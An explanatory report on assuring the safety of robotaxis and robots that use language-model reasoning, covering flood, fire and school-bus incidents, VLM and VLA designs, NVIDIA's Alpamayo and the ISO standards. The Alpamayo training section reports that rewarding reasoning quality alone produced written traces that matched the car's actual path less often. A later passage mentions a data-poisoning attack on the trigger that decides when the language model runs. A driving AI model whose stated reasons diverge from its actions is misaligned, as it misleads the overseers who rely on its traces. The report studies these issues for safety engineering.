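# Safety assurance for autonomous vehicles and robots that use language-model reasoning in unforeseen situations

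## What it means to assure a machine in a situation no one planned for

Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence that outsiders can examine, that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. For an elevator or a factory press, engineers can come fairly close to listing everything the machine will encounter. They can't do this for a driverless car or a robot that works among the public. A driverless car runs on an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task while it is on. The ADS will eventually encounter a situation its developers didn't anticipate, and some developers now use language models to help decide what to do when that happens. The assurance engineer then has the difficult job of making trustworthy claims about future decisions in situations that nobody can describe in advance.

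### Floods, smoke, police and school buses

On April 20, 2026, a flood in San Antonio swept away an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. Another Waymo had run into high water in the city about two weeks earlier, according to GovTech's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. After the second incident, Waymo shut down its service there and filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), describes an event on April 20 in which a car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept driving.

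While it worked on a final fix, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles off faster roads at times of flood risk. A month later, this restriction failed during a storm in Atlanta. The streets flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any alert and before Waymo's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes the ride of one passenger, a videographer for the local paper, whose car got stuck three times. The last time was under a bridge, where the car took the lane with more water while human drivers were getting through in the other. The paper asked how a Waymo would respond to a flood from a burst water main, which no weather alert would cover, and the company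 did not answer. Waymo suspended service in six cities that month, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). In November it also paused service in San Francisco after several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

On June 20, 2026, an empty car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove into a fire scene that heavy smoke hid from view and that crews had not yet coned off. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped, and a remote employee guided it out in reverse. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox searched its records and found no similar event, tightened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, and by July 15 had sent new software to all 105 of its cars on public roads. NHTSA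 was in talks with Zoox throughout, and on July 8 it wrote to every driverless developer. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, called the inability to handle emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", and refused to let companies treat such scenes as "edge cases".

In late November 2025, a Waymo carrying a passenger drove through a Los Angeles intersection where officers were making a high-risk arrest. The incident is a weaker example of failure than the headlines suggested, since plenty of human drivers might have done the same thing. *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff* (El-Bawab, Stone and Looft, 2025) gives both sides' accounts. The police had not yet blocked that street, and they said the car did not affect their tactics. Waymo said other vehicles were using the same route and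 its own was near the scene for no more than 15 seconds. The police closed the street afterwards, and Waymo promised to learn from the incident.

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed such buses, often after stopping first. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an interaction between two pieces of software. The automated driving system had features to keep it from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. With that change, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path. Waymo updated 3,067 vehicles in November and filed the recall in December.

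The Austin school district had meanwhile asked Waymo to stay off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. The company refused, a district spokesperson said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). More violations followed the update, and one of them had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote human agent a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, since most of the incidents it was reviewing came after the fix.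 Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

The filings on the floods, the smoke and the school buses do not mention a language model, so these cases are not evidence about language-model reasoning. The school-bus filing uses the word "reasoned" for what the ADS did, but nothing in it points to more than ordinary planning software. The cases are still useful for the kind of situation they involve and for where things went wrong. Zoox's software could miss the smoke, but the car in the April flood had seen the water, and the cars in Austin had often stopped for the bus. Those cars might well have passed a test of whether they recognize water or buses. Their errors came afterwards, in how they acted on a scene they had more or less recognized.

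Waymo's flood restriction narrowed the cars' operational design domain (ODD), the standard term for the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions a system is designed for. An ODD might include a 40 mph road in light rain and exclude the same road during a flash flood. The exclusion helps only if the flood is detected in time, and in Atlanta it was not. A car that cannot continue should reach what is called a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop in a suitable place, such as a highway shoulder. The NTSB notes that at this level of automation, the system has to manage that stop without a human taking over. It also needs some understanding of the scene to find a suitable place. The first time the videographer's car got stuck in Atlanta, it was pulling over for safety into a flooded church parking lot.

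### Three kinds of novelty

A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model when it differs from the data used to train and test the model. Heavy snow is OOD for a car whose data all come from Phoenix, but not for one whose data come from Minneapolis. The long tail is the many kinds of situations that are each rare but together common for a driver, such as a mattress on the highway, a funeral procession, or a loose horse.

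Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 kinds of odd scene and each turns up once in 10 million miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet any particular kind about once in a thousand years, but would meet one kind or another roughly every year. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation in 2025, and at that pace it would meet 200 such scenes a week. The regulator's impatience with the phrase "edge case" seems fair, because a scene that is rare for one driver, such as a fire, is routine for a fleet. School buses aren't rare even for a single week of the fleet's driving. Waymo's safety chief said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the fleet encounters them thousands of times a week. Some failures in strange-looking scenes are ordinary software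 defects in situations that everyone had planned for.

Where the novelty is real, it can lie in different places, and it matters which.

Sometimes the vehicle or robot encounters something new. Waymo (2026) has used its World Model, a generative simulator, to create scenes of a tornado and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The problem in such cases is at least well posed. The input looks unlike the training data, so there is some hope of detecting the difference, and developers can collect or simulate more examples.

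A situation can be new even when every object in it is familiar. Cones, trucks and workers are common sights for a robotaxi, but a particular layout of them across a freeway means that the lane is closed. A detector that looks for strange objects would find nothing to flag in such a scene. In July 2026 Waymo reported that its cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the car failed to recognize the zone, or it gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. The problem continued, and on November 11 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents that included three of its cars entering a closed section of U.S. 101 (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

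A scene can also look ordinary when its meaning has changed, as when a police officer holds up a hand at a clear intersection with a green light. Waymo also issued a recall over this kind of situation, in November 2026, after a collision. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes the collision briefly, and *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, gives more detail. The car interpreted the officer's signal correctly and stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the way ahead looked empty, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came from behind an obstruction. The ADS had recognized the order but did not retain it. In another of the November incidents, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280, where the road ahead was clear because the patrol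 cars were holding traffic back.

Novelty of meaning is the hardest of these for conventional safety engineering, because the usual physical warnings, such as an object in the lane or an imminent collision, are missing. The right action depends on who has authority over the road, what that person wants, and whether the instruction still applies. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said of automated vehicles, "But, many times, it can't understand context." A scene can also be new in more than one way. At the Zoox fire, the smoke was an unusual sight, and it also meant that people were working behind it.

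### Why developers brought in language models

Driving logs mostly record ordinary driving and rarely include events such as tornadoes. But text and images from the web contain many examples of floods, fires, police officers and road closures. The case for using language models in rare situations is that the general knowledge they learn from this material may cover situations missing from the driving data.

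A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Driving VLM", which the company trained using Google's Gemini model and then tuned on its own driving data. In Waymo's example, the VLM identifies from camera images that a vehicle ahead is on fire. If the lanes are physically clear, a system that only checks for free space would drive past, but the VLM can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds the case of an officer giving hand signals at a collision. It also says that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and have poor spatial awareness, so they supply "hints" while faster components drive.

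A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces the action itself, such as a path to drive. For example, Waymo's research model EMMA takes camera images, a command such as "turn left" and a record of the car's recent motion, and returns the points the car should pass through next (Vanhoucke's slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*). Many VLAs also write text about the scene and the decision, called a reasoning trace, before or alongside the action. For the officer at the green light, the trace might read, "An officer is stopping traffic, so I will wait." Waymo's production system seems to have something similar, since *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists "rationales" among the outputs of its foundation model.

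Part of the public evidence that general knowledge carries over to unforeseen situations comes from demonstrations. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2025), Waymo's Jyh-Jing Hwang showed Gemini a video in which a flock of birds takes off in front of the car. Gemini described the event and advised slowing down and staying alert, which Hwang called a "perfect answer". After another clip, which involved a fallen scooter rider, Hwang concluded that such models generalize well to rare events. He may be right, but presenters choose their clips, and the bird clip doesn't test the model much because "slow down and stay alert" is good advice in almost any odd scene. A good description also may not lead to good driving. In the April flood, the car already had the information that the water might be too deep, so a model that only repeated this would have changed nothing.

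### What makes these models hard to assure

A tester can tabulate how often a traffic-light classifier confuses its few possible answers, but a vision-language model (VLM) can return any sentence, and two sentences that differ by one word may call for opposite maneuvers. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) as a probability distribution, π(a | o, l), which gives the chance of each action *a* given everything observed so far, *o*, and an instruction in ordinary language, *l*. Nobody can enumerate the values of *o* and *l*, and even rewording an instruction formally creates a new input.

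Testers also have no complete specification to test against. If engineers could write down the right response to every scene, they would program it and leave the language model out. They use the model for cases that no written requirement covers, so a tester has nothing to compare its answers with in those cases. Training doesn't fill the gap. Li and colleagues explain that most vision-language-action models learn by imitation. Training adjusts the model to make the actions in recorded expert demonstrations as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of −log π(a | o, l) over the recorded steps. That sum contains no term for a situation nobody recorded, so the model's behavior there is a by-product of what it learned elsewhere. The behavior may be sensible, but neither the specification nor the training objective requires it to be.

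The company that puts the model on the road may not control its training data. Li and colleagues point out that pretraining on web-scale data exposes a model to the biases and misinformation in it, and that the later demonstrations can come from unvetted sources. One widely used robot collection pools about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions. A carmaker that licenses a model may not know what was in its training data, and so cannot say with confidence which scenes are OOD for it. A test scene that looks novel to the carmaker may appear many times in the training data. Waymo is probably better placed than most, because its parent company also owns Gemini's developer.

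Language models in chatbots have all of these problems too, but in a vehicle the mistakes are physical, and no content filter can undo a maneuver. The mistakes also compound, because each action changes what the car senses next. For example, a wrong turn into a flooded street leaves the car with fewer good options.

### The order of the work

Assurance addresses these difficulties roughly in sequence. For the flooded road, a team would first settle whether the language model can only suggest that the water looks deep or can itself turn the car around. The team can then look for hazards by asking what happens when that suggestion is wrong, late or missing. Next, the car needs some way to detect that a situation is unfamiliar, preferably faster than a weather alert would. Detection is of little use without a fallback, so the engineers also have to design what the car does next, including where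 it may stop. Stopping can itself be dangerous, as when Waymo's cars halted in mid-street during a San Francisco power outage, or when a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian while pulling over. If the engineers want to rely on the model's reasoning trace, they have to check whether the written reasons are connected to the action. They then need evidence that the whole arrangement works often enough, which is slow to gather for events that a car meets once in millions of miles.

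A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aurora, a driverless-truck company, spent years building one. According to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road to Safety*, the company drove more than three million miles with safety drivers aboard before its first commercial driverless runs in May 2025. Those miles are evidence, but Aurora also has to explain in its safety case why driving them on those roads and in that weather justifies taking the driver out. A company's safety board or a regulator then has to decide whether that argument is good enough.

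## Deciding what the language model is allowed to decide

A team that wants a language model to help with a scene like the flooded road in San Antonio can give it very different amounts of power. The model might help train a smaller driving network and never run in the car. It might run in the car and send the planner a hint that the water looks deep. Or it might produce the path that turns the car around. The team has to prove something different in each case, and language models are slow, which limits the options.

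### How far the car travels while the model works

An automated driving system has to update its steering and speed roughly every 20 to 100 milliseconds, but a vision-language model (VLM) running on typical in-car hardware takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to produce a single answer. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2026) gives both figures in a survey of ways to make these models more efficient.

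A car moving at 30 meters per second (about 67 mph) travels 15 meters during the fastest of those answers (0.5 seconds) and 60 meters during the slowest (2 seconds). The control loop would have run between 5 and 100 times in the meantime. At the flooded road's 40 mph limit, the car would travel about 9 to 36 meters, which could determine whether it stops before reaching the water.

The car is still under control during the wait because the planner normally produces a path several seconds long, and a faster controller keeps following it. But that path, or the advice behind it, may no longer be right if the scene has changed. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 meters per second moves 2.8 meters in two seconds, most of the width of a lane.

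Slow-and-fast designs work around this delay. An early example is DriveVLM-Dual, from *DriveVLM* (2024). As *LightEMMA* (2025) describes it, a VLM analyzes complex scenes and produces paths at a low frequency, while a conventional branch locates objects in three dimensions and refines those paths at a high frequency. The control loop does not have to wait for the VLM, but Guo and Su note that the VLM's output may be out of date by the time the car acts on it.

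Suppose the VLM recommends passing a stopped truck, and a cyclist then moves into the gap. The fast branch will probably detect the cyclist, because a cyclist is an ordinary obstacle. It is less likely to detect a change in what a scene means, such as when an officer who waved the car on then raises a hand to stop it. The designers added the VLM because the fast branch is weak at interpreting such scenes, so they can't rely on the fast branch to detect when the VLM's interpretation is out of date.

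A team that relies on slow advice has to specify how long each kind stays valid and what cancels it, and then test those rules as seriously as it tests the model. Giving all advice the same short expiry time would not be enough, because an order to stop usually holds until someone lifts it, while permission to go may be good for only a second. In the collision behind Waymo's November recall, the officer's order to stop lapsed too early, as soon as traffic hid the officer.

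### Four levels of language use

Guo and Su sort driving models by how much language computation they run on the road. Developers can use language only in training, replace written reasoning with hidden numerical states, call the language model only for hard scenes, or run it on every frame (each new set of camera images).

This scale measures computation, but an assurance team also needs to know how much authority the model has. A model that runs on every frame may only supply hints, while one that runs once an hour may make the final decision on whether to enter the water.

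**A language model can be used only in training**, leaving an ordinary vision-based driving network in the car. One way to do this is distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the internal signals of a large "teacher". *Orion-Lite* (Gu, Cavagnero and Dubbelman, 2026) starts from ORION, a driving model built around a language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and replaces that language model with a network of 0.1 billion parameters. The smaller network was trained to match both the signal that ORION's language model had passed to its path planner and recorded driving.

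The test was Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in a simulator. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions, red-light violations and other infractions. Orion-Lite scored 80.6 and completed 55.5% of the routes successfully, while its teacher scored 77.7 and completed 54.6%. Orion-Lite took 267 milliseconds per step, compared with 806 for the teacher. Even without a language model, Orion-Lite was too slow for a 100-millisecond loop on the workstation card used in the test, mainly because of its large vision encoder, which turns images into numbers.

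The experiment can't show that language models are unnecessary for driving. Gu and colleagues explain that models like ORION usually drive in a "direct" mode, with a fixed prompt and no written reasoning, so the student beat a teacher that was not reasoning in words. The student also kept ORION's vision encoder, which had trained alongside the language model. Gu and colleagues report scores of both 73.9 and 77.4 for what appears to be the same student trained on recorded paths alone, a gap wider than the student's small 2.9-point lead over its teacher. Most importantly for unforeseen situations, the benchmark covers 44 known types of scenario, and Gu and colleagues recommend adding long-tail scenes to find out whether driving needs language-model reasoning.

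This level is attractive for assurance because the car does a predictable amount of computation and produces no text that could be wrong or late. It is unclear how much of the teacher's general knowledge the student keeps. Orion-Lite learned from 950 short clips, and a student could match its teacher on all of them but still lack whatever the teacher had learned about floods. The team therefore has to test the student itself on rare scenes and can't rely on the teacher's results.

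In **hidden reasoning**, the model still works through intermediate steps while driving, but the steps are lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey from NVIDIA, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that words are a poor medium for driving decisions. They point out that "trash bin" and "stalled car" have very different meanings, but a driver should avoid both objects in the same way. Hidden steps are also faster, and Guo and Su found several methods reported to speed up reasoning by a factor of 5 to 10.

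The gain is not always that large. Tang and colleagues cite OneVL, which scored 88.84 on a planning benchmark in 4.46 seconds, while a version with written reasoning scored 88.29 in 6.58 seconds. Even in 4.46 seconds, a car moving at 30 meters per second would travel 134 meters.

However, neither a person nor a runtime monitor can check this reasoning by reading it. The hidden states may not even contain any reasoning, since Guo and Su report that they can degenerate into trivial ones unless training supervises them directly. A team that chooses this level has to rely on the car's behavior, or on tools that probe the network's internal signals. Losing readable reasoning is a serious problem when the language model was chosen to handle scenes that the tests don't cover.

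*From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents DualDriveVLA, which uses its vision-language model (VLM) in about 15% of scenarios. A vision-only network first proposes a path. A separate scorer, trained to predict a benchmark's marks for safety, progress and comfort, grades that path, and the car uses it if the grade reaches a threshold. Otherwise the VLM branch proposes its own path, and the scorer chooses among the two proposals and nine blends of them. The VLM can therefore add options, but the scorer makes the choice. The planner uses the VLM's internal signals and the VLM writes no explanation, so there is no reasoning trace to inspect.

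DualDriveVLA scored 91.00 out of 100 on version 1 of NAVSIM, a benchmark in which other road users do not react to the planned path. The VLM branch alone scored 90.80 and the vision-only branch 88.88. Average latency fell from about 280 milliseconds with the VLM always on to about 150.

Ang and colleagues looked at 279 scenarios in which the VLM and vision-only branches scored very differently. The VLM branch scored higher in 12 of the 15 scenarios with work zones or cones and in all 12 with blocked views or dense clutter, while the vision-only branch scored higher in 55 of the 92 with simple lane keeping. The counts are small, but they support the idea that a VLM is worth using in complicated scenes. The vision-only branch still did better in about a quarter of the complex cases, so handing every hard scene to the VLM would be a mistake.

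The average latency doesn't show how slow the system is on hard scenes, which matters most for safety. If the two branches run one after the other and each VLM call takes the full 280 milliseconds, an average of 150 milliseconds implies roughly 110 on easy scenes and 390 on hard ones. The car would get its slowest answers when it most needs help, so a team should set its deadline by the latency on hard scenes.

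It also has to show that the VLM gets called when it should. In Waymo's example of the burning vehicle, a path straight past could score well if the scorer doesn't account for the danger of the fire, and then the VLM would never run. Ang and colleagues also tried to choose between the branches using the networks' internal signals alone, but the best attempt raised the score only from 90.80 to 90.96. Guo and Su conclude that nobody has a principled rule for when to call the language model, and that researchers judge these triggers by efficiency without examining what happens when a hard scene is mistaken for an easy one. Detectors of unfamiliar scenes are one candidate for the trigger. Attackers can also target the trigger, and Guo and Su cite an attack that succeeded 90% of the time after tampering with 10% of the training data.

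**Language on every frame.** Running the language model on every frame removes the need for a trigger and can provide a written reason for every decision. But the model then has to meet the deadline every time, and any error it makes can reach the steering. Guo and Su warn that training on text rewards a model more for matching the habits of language than for matching what the cameras saw, so it can describe things that aren't there even without an attack. Smaller models make the deadline easier to meet. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, MindDrive, which uses a language model of 0.5 billion parameters, scored 78.0 on Bench2Drive, about the same as the 7-billion-parameter ORION. Again, the benchmark can't show whether the smaller model has learned as much about rare scenes.

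### Alpamayo, a worked example

The chip maker NVIDIA has published an unusually detailed account of a vision-language-action model that reasons on every frame. The research paper is *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). NVIDIA (2026) announced the open model, Alpamayo 1, on January 5, and its developer page for the model refers readers to the R1 paper. Alpamayo 1 combines a backbone of 8.2 billion parameters with a path-generating part of 2.3 billion. The version list in NVIDIA's *LLM Info* now calls it Alpamayo 1 Nano and includes a later version, 1.5 Nano, with the same nominal size of 10 billion parameters.

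The latest version on that list is Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA announced on May 31, 2026, and whose weights were released on August 4. According to NVIDIA, reports give its size as either 32 or 34 billion parameters because it combines a 32-billion-parameter reasoner with a 2-billion-parameter path generator. It adds support for cameras all around the car, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. In December, NVIDIA (2026) published a guide to using Alpamayo for robot navigation.

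Most of the driving results in *Alpamayo-R1* come from versions with 0.5 or 3 billion parameters. These results are good evidence about the method but only a rough guide to how the released models perform.

#### From camera images to a path

In the R1 experiments, the model received two seconds of video from wide-angle and telephoto front cameras, the car's recent motion and, in some tests, the planned route. At run time, the model receives a fixed prompt to write out its reasoning and then output the path, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026).

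NVIDIA calls the written reasoning a chain of causation. It is meant to link a driving decision to its visible causes and leave out everything else. A trace might read, "The car is moving right within its lane because construction barriers block the left side." To write training examples, human annotators first list possible causes from two seconds of video. They then watch the next six seconds, record what the driver did and connect it to those causes. Listing the causes first keeps them from explaining a decision by something the driver could not yet have seen. An automated version of the process, which uses models such as GPT-5, labeled most of the 700,000 video segments.

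Annotators can record any relevant cause, which could be deep water or an officer's raised hand, but they must choose the decision from a list of 15, such as yielding, changing lanes or pulling over. The list is a weak limit on what the language model may decide, because it restricts only the labels. Nothing in the published design stops the trained model from writing a decision that isn't on the list.

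A second network, the action expert, produces the path. It doesn't output positions directly. It generates 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second, which give the car's acceleration and how sharply its path curves. Let *a* be the sequence from a recorded drive and *ε* a sequence of random noise. Training blends the two,

a_t = t·a + (1 − t)·ε,

and teaches the network to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the recorded drive. In the car, the network starts from pure noise at *t* = 0 and takes five or ten small steps in the predicted direction until *t* = 1. Simple equations of motion then convert the result into positions. A car at 10 meters per second with an acceleration of −2, for example, is traveling at 9.8 meters per second a tenth of a second later. The method avoids paths that a car could not physically follow, and it is much quicker than writing the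 path out as text.

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that every layer of the action expert can draw on the language model's stored internal signals for the images and the car's motion, as well as for the written trace. The action expert can therefore get information about the scene without relying on the trace, so the path could be bad even when the trace is right, and vice versa. Outside researchers have tested how closely the path and the trace are connected in practice.

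#### Training the model to match its words

NVIDIA started from Cosmos-Reason, its own VLM for robots and vehicles, and trained it in three stages. The first taught the model to produce paths. The second had it imitate the chain-of-causation examples together with the recorded driving. The third used reinforcement learning, in which the model generated its own traces and paths and received rewards for good ones.

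For one reward, a larger reasoning model graded each trace from 0 to 5 against a reference trace. The second was 1 if simple rules found that the trace and the path described the same maneuver, and 0 otherwise. The third favored safe, smooth paths close to the recorded one. *Alpamayo-R1* reports what each reward contributed in the 0.5-billion-parameter version of the model. Path error here is the average displacement error (ADE) of the model's most likely path.

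| Rewards in the third stage | Path error | Reasoning grade | Trace matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (second stage only) | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasoning (second row), the traces got much better grades but agreed less with the car's path. A reviewer who read only the traces would have seen a clear improvement, which should worry anyone who plans to rely on written reasons. The consistency reward fixed most of this, but the traces and the path still did not match in about one case in six (last row).

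A trace scores 0 if the matching rules can't place its decision on the list, even when the decision is sensible. Training therefore pushes the model toward maneuvers its designers had already thought of, even for situations they didn't foresee.

#### What NVIDIA measured

The open-loop tests compared planned paths with recorded ones. On a set of difficult scenes, the closest of six candidate paths was off by an average of 0.868 meters for the model that wrote out a full chain of causation before producing a path, 0.928 for one that only named its maneuvers first, and 0.994 for one that produced no text. The full chain therefore reduced the error by about 12%, and about half of that gain came from naming the maneuver. Scoring only the closest of six paths makes all three models look more accurate than they are, because a car can follow only one.

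NVIDIA ran closed-loop tests on 75 difficult 20-second scenarios in its AlpaSim simulator. The reasoning model drove off the road in 11% of them, against 17% for the path-only model, which is a meaningful difference if it holds up. The paper also reports a 25% reduction in close encounters with other road users, but this was a fall from 4% to 3%, less than one scenario out of 75, with margins of error of two to three percentage points. The average distance between such events rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometers. When NVIDIA left out encounters in which another vehicle came up from behind, it rose only from 0.86 to 0.87. Other road users in the simulator followed their recorded movements whatever the car did, so the test couldn't show how well the model negotiates with people who respond to it.

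NVIDIA then put the model in a test car, which drove through city traffic without a human taking over. The paper gives no mileage or number of trips, and its illustrated example is a stop at a red light followed by a turn. The test shows that the model can run in a real car, but not how it handles rare events.

The reported response time was 99 milliseconds, just inside the usual limit, and 70 of those were spent writing a trace of 40 tokens (words or parts of words). At the same rate, a 100-token trace would raise the total to about 204 milliseconds, so the model meets the limit partly because its traces are very short. NVIDIA measured this on a powerful workstation graphics card, and a carmaker would have to repeat the measurement with its own model on the computer in its cars.

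That model may not be Alpamayo. IT-Online's *Nvidia's Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) describes the models as teacher models for developers to adapt and distill, not to run directly in the vehicle. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo 2 Super AI model for safer robotaxis* reports that NVIDIA intends the newest version for the same purpose. A carmaker could use Alpamayo to train a student model that writes no text, so that language is used only in training and not on every frame. The car's safety case would then need evidence about the student, and Alpamayo's traces would not show why the student made a particular decision.

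### What runs on public roads

Published research models are a poor guide to what a company's fleet uses. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists Waymo's EMMA and Wayve's LINGO-2 as models that produce both a description and a path, but this doesn't establish that either model drives a car with passengers in it. Similarly, IT-Online names Lucid, JLR and Uber as companies interested in Alpamayo, but their interest doesn't show that they have deployed it.

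Waymo has said more about its own system. The VLM "hints" it describes amount to a slow-and-fast design in which the language model advises. It is unclear from the description whether the VLM runs all the time or only on hard scenes, how old a hint can be before the planner drops it, and whether the planner can overrule a hint to stop.

Those details would matter in an investigation. If a car with such a system drove into a flood, the VLM might have missed the water, recognized it too late or never run, or the planner might have given too little weight to a correct warning. Each fault needs a different repair. An outsider can't even tell from the recall filings on the floods, the smoke and the school buses whether those cars were running a language model.

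## Finding the hazards, and what the safety standards ask

Once a team has decided how much authority the language model gets, it has to work out how the model could get someone hurt. Several published standards describe how to do this, and carmakers have a legal reason to follow them. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) explains that product laws typically require development to match the state of the art, which standards help define. None of the main standards gives much guidance on language-model reasoning, so a team needs to know the limits of each one.

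### What each standard covers

ISO 26262 covers faults such as a failed chip or a programming mistake in the braking software, either of which might make a car run a red light. Its subject is functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The current edition dates from 2018. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is revising it, and on October 14, 2026 opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of one part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*. The draft still excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken.

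A car can also run a red light even when every part is working, for example because low sun washed out the camera image. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such hazards. The standard's term for the underlying weakness is "functional insufficiency". It can be in the specification (nobody required the car to cope with low sun) or in performance (the camera can't do what the specification requires). The low sun is a "triggering condition", the circumstance that turns the weakness into dangerous behavior.

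ISO 21448 expressly covers insufficiencies in AI algorithms, so it applies to a language model that misreads an officer. ISO is at an early stage of revising the standard. The scope of the working draft, which ISO began to study in July 2026, includes remote assistance that affects the vehicle's decisions. That would cover the remote agent in Austin who gave a Waymo the wrong answer about a school bus.

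ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI components. It covers how a developer sets safety requirements for the component, manages its training data, tests it and argues that it is safe enough. It leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards, and ISO states that it does not go into the details of any specific AI method, even deep neural networks. The British standards body, BSI, published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), about a component that detects objects, which is a much narrower job than giving advice in words.

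Language models may get more attention in the next version. *Safety Engineering Challenges in LLM Era*, a set of slides giving the personal views of Ramesh, a General Motors researcher, points out that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 predate recent generative AI. It also reports that the group behind ISO/PAS 8800 was considering whether to include language-model systems. ISO registered two parts of the new series on October 7, 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to define terms, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is to set general requirements and leave room for "new AI methods". Neither scope mentions language models. In June, work began on a report about ISO/PAS 8800 use cases and on another called *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

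The remaining two documents deal with the whole automated driving system (ADS). ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, gives guidance on design, testing and what to do after launch. It covers only levels 3 and 4 of automation, where the system does all the driving within its operational design domain (ODD). A human must take over on request at level 3 but not at level 4. ISO marked the document for revision in December 2025, about seven months after publishing it.

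UL 4600, from the US standards organization UL, is built around the safety case. The third edition, which is still current, added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision and covers the services and infrastructure they depend on. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the standard's requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and says design teams are expected to add to the standard's lists of things to consider. So a company could meet every requirement and still miss a hazard.

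### Shrinking the unknown part

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they make the car behave dangerously.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A clear green light on a dry road | A red light in low sun, which testers have seen the camera miss |
| **Unknown** | An odd scene that the car would happen to handle well | An odd scene that the car would handle badly |

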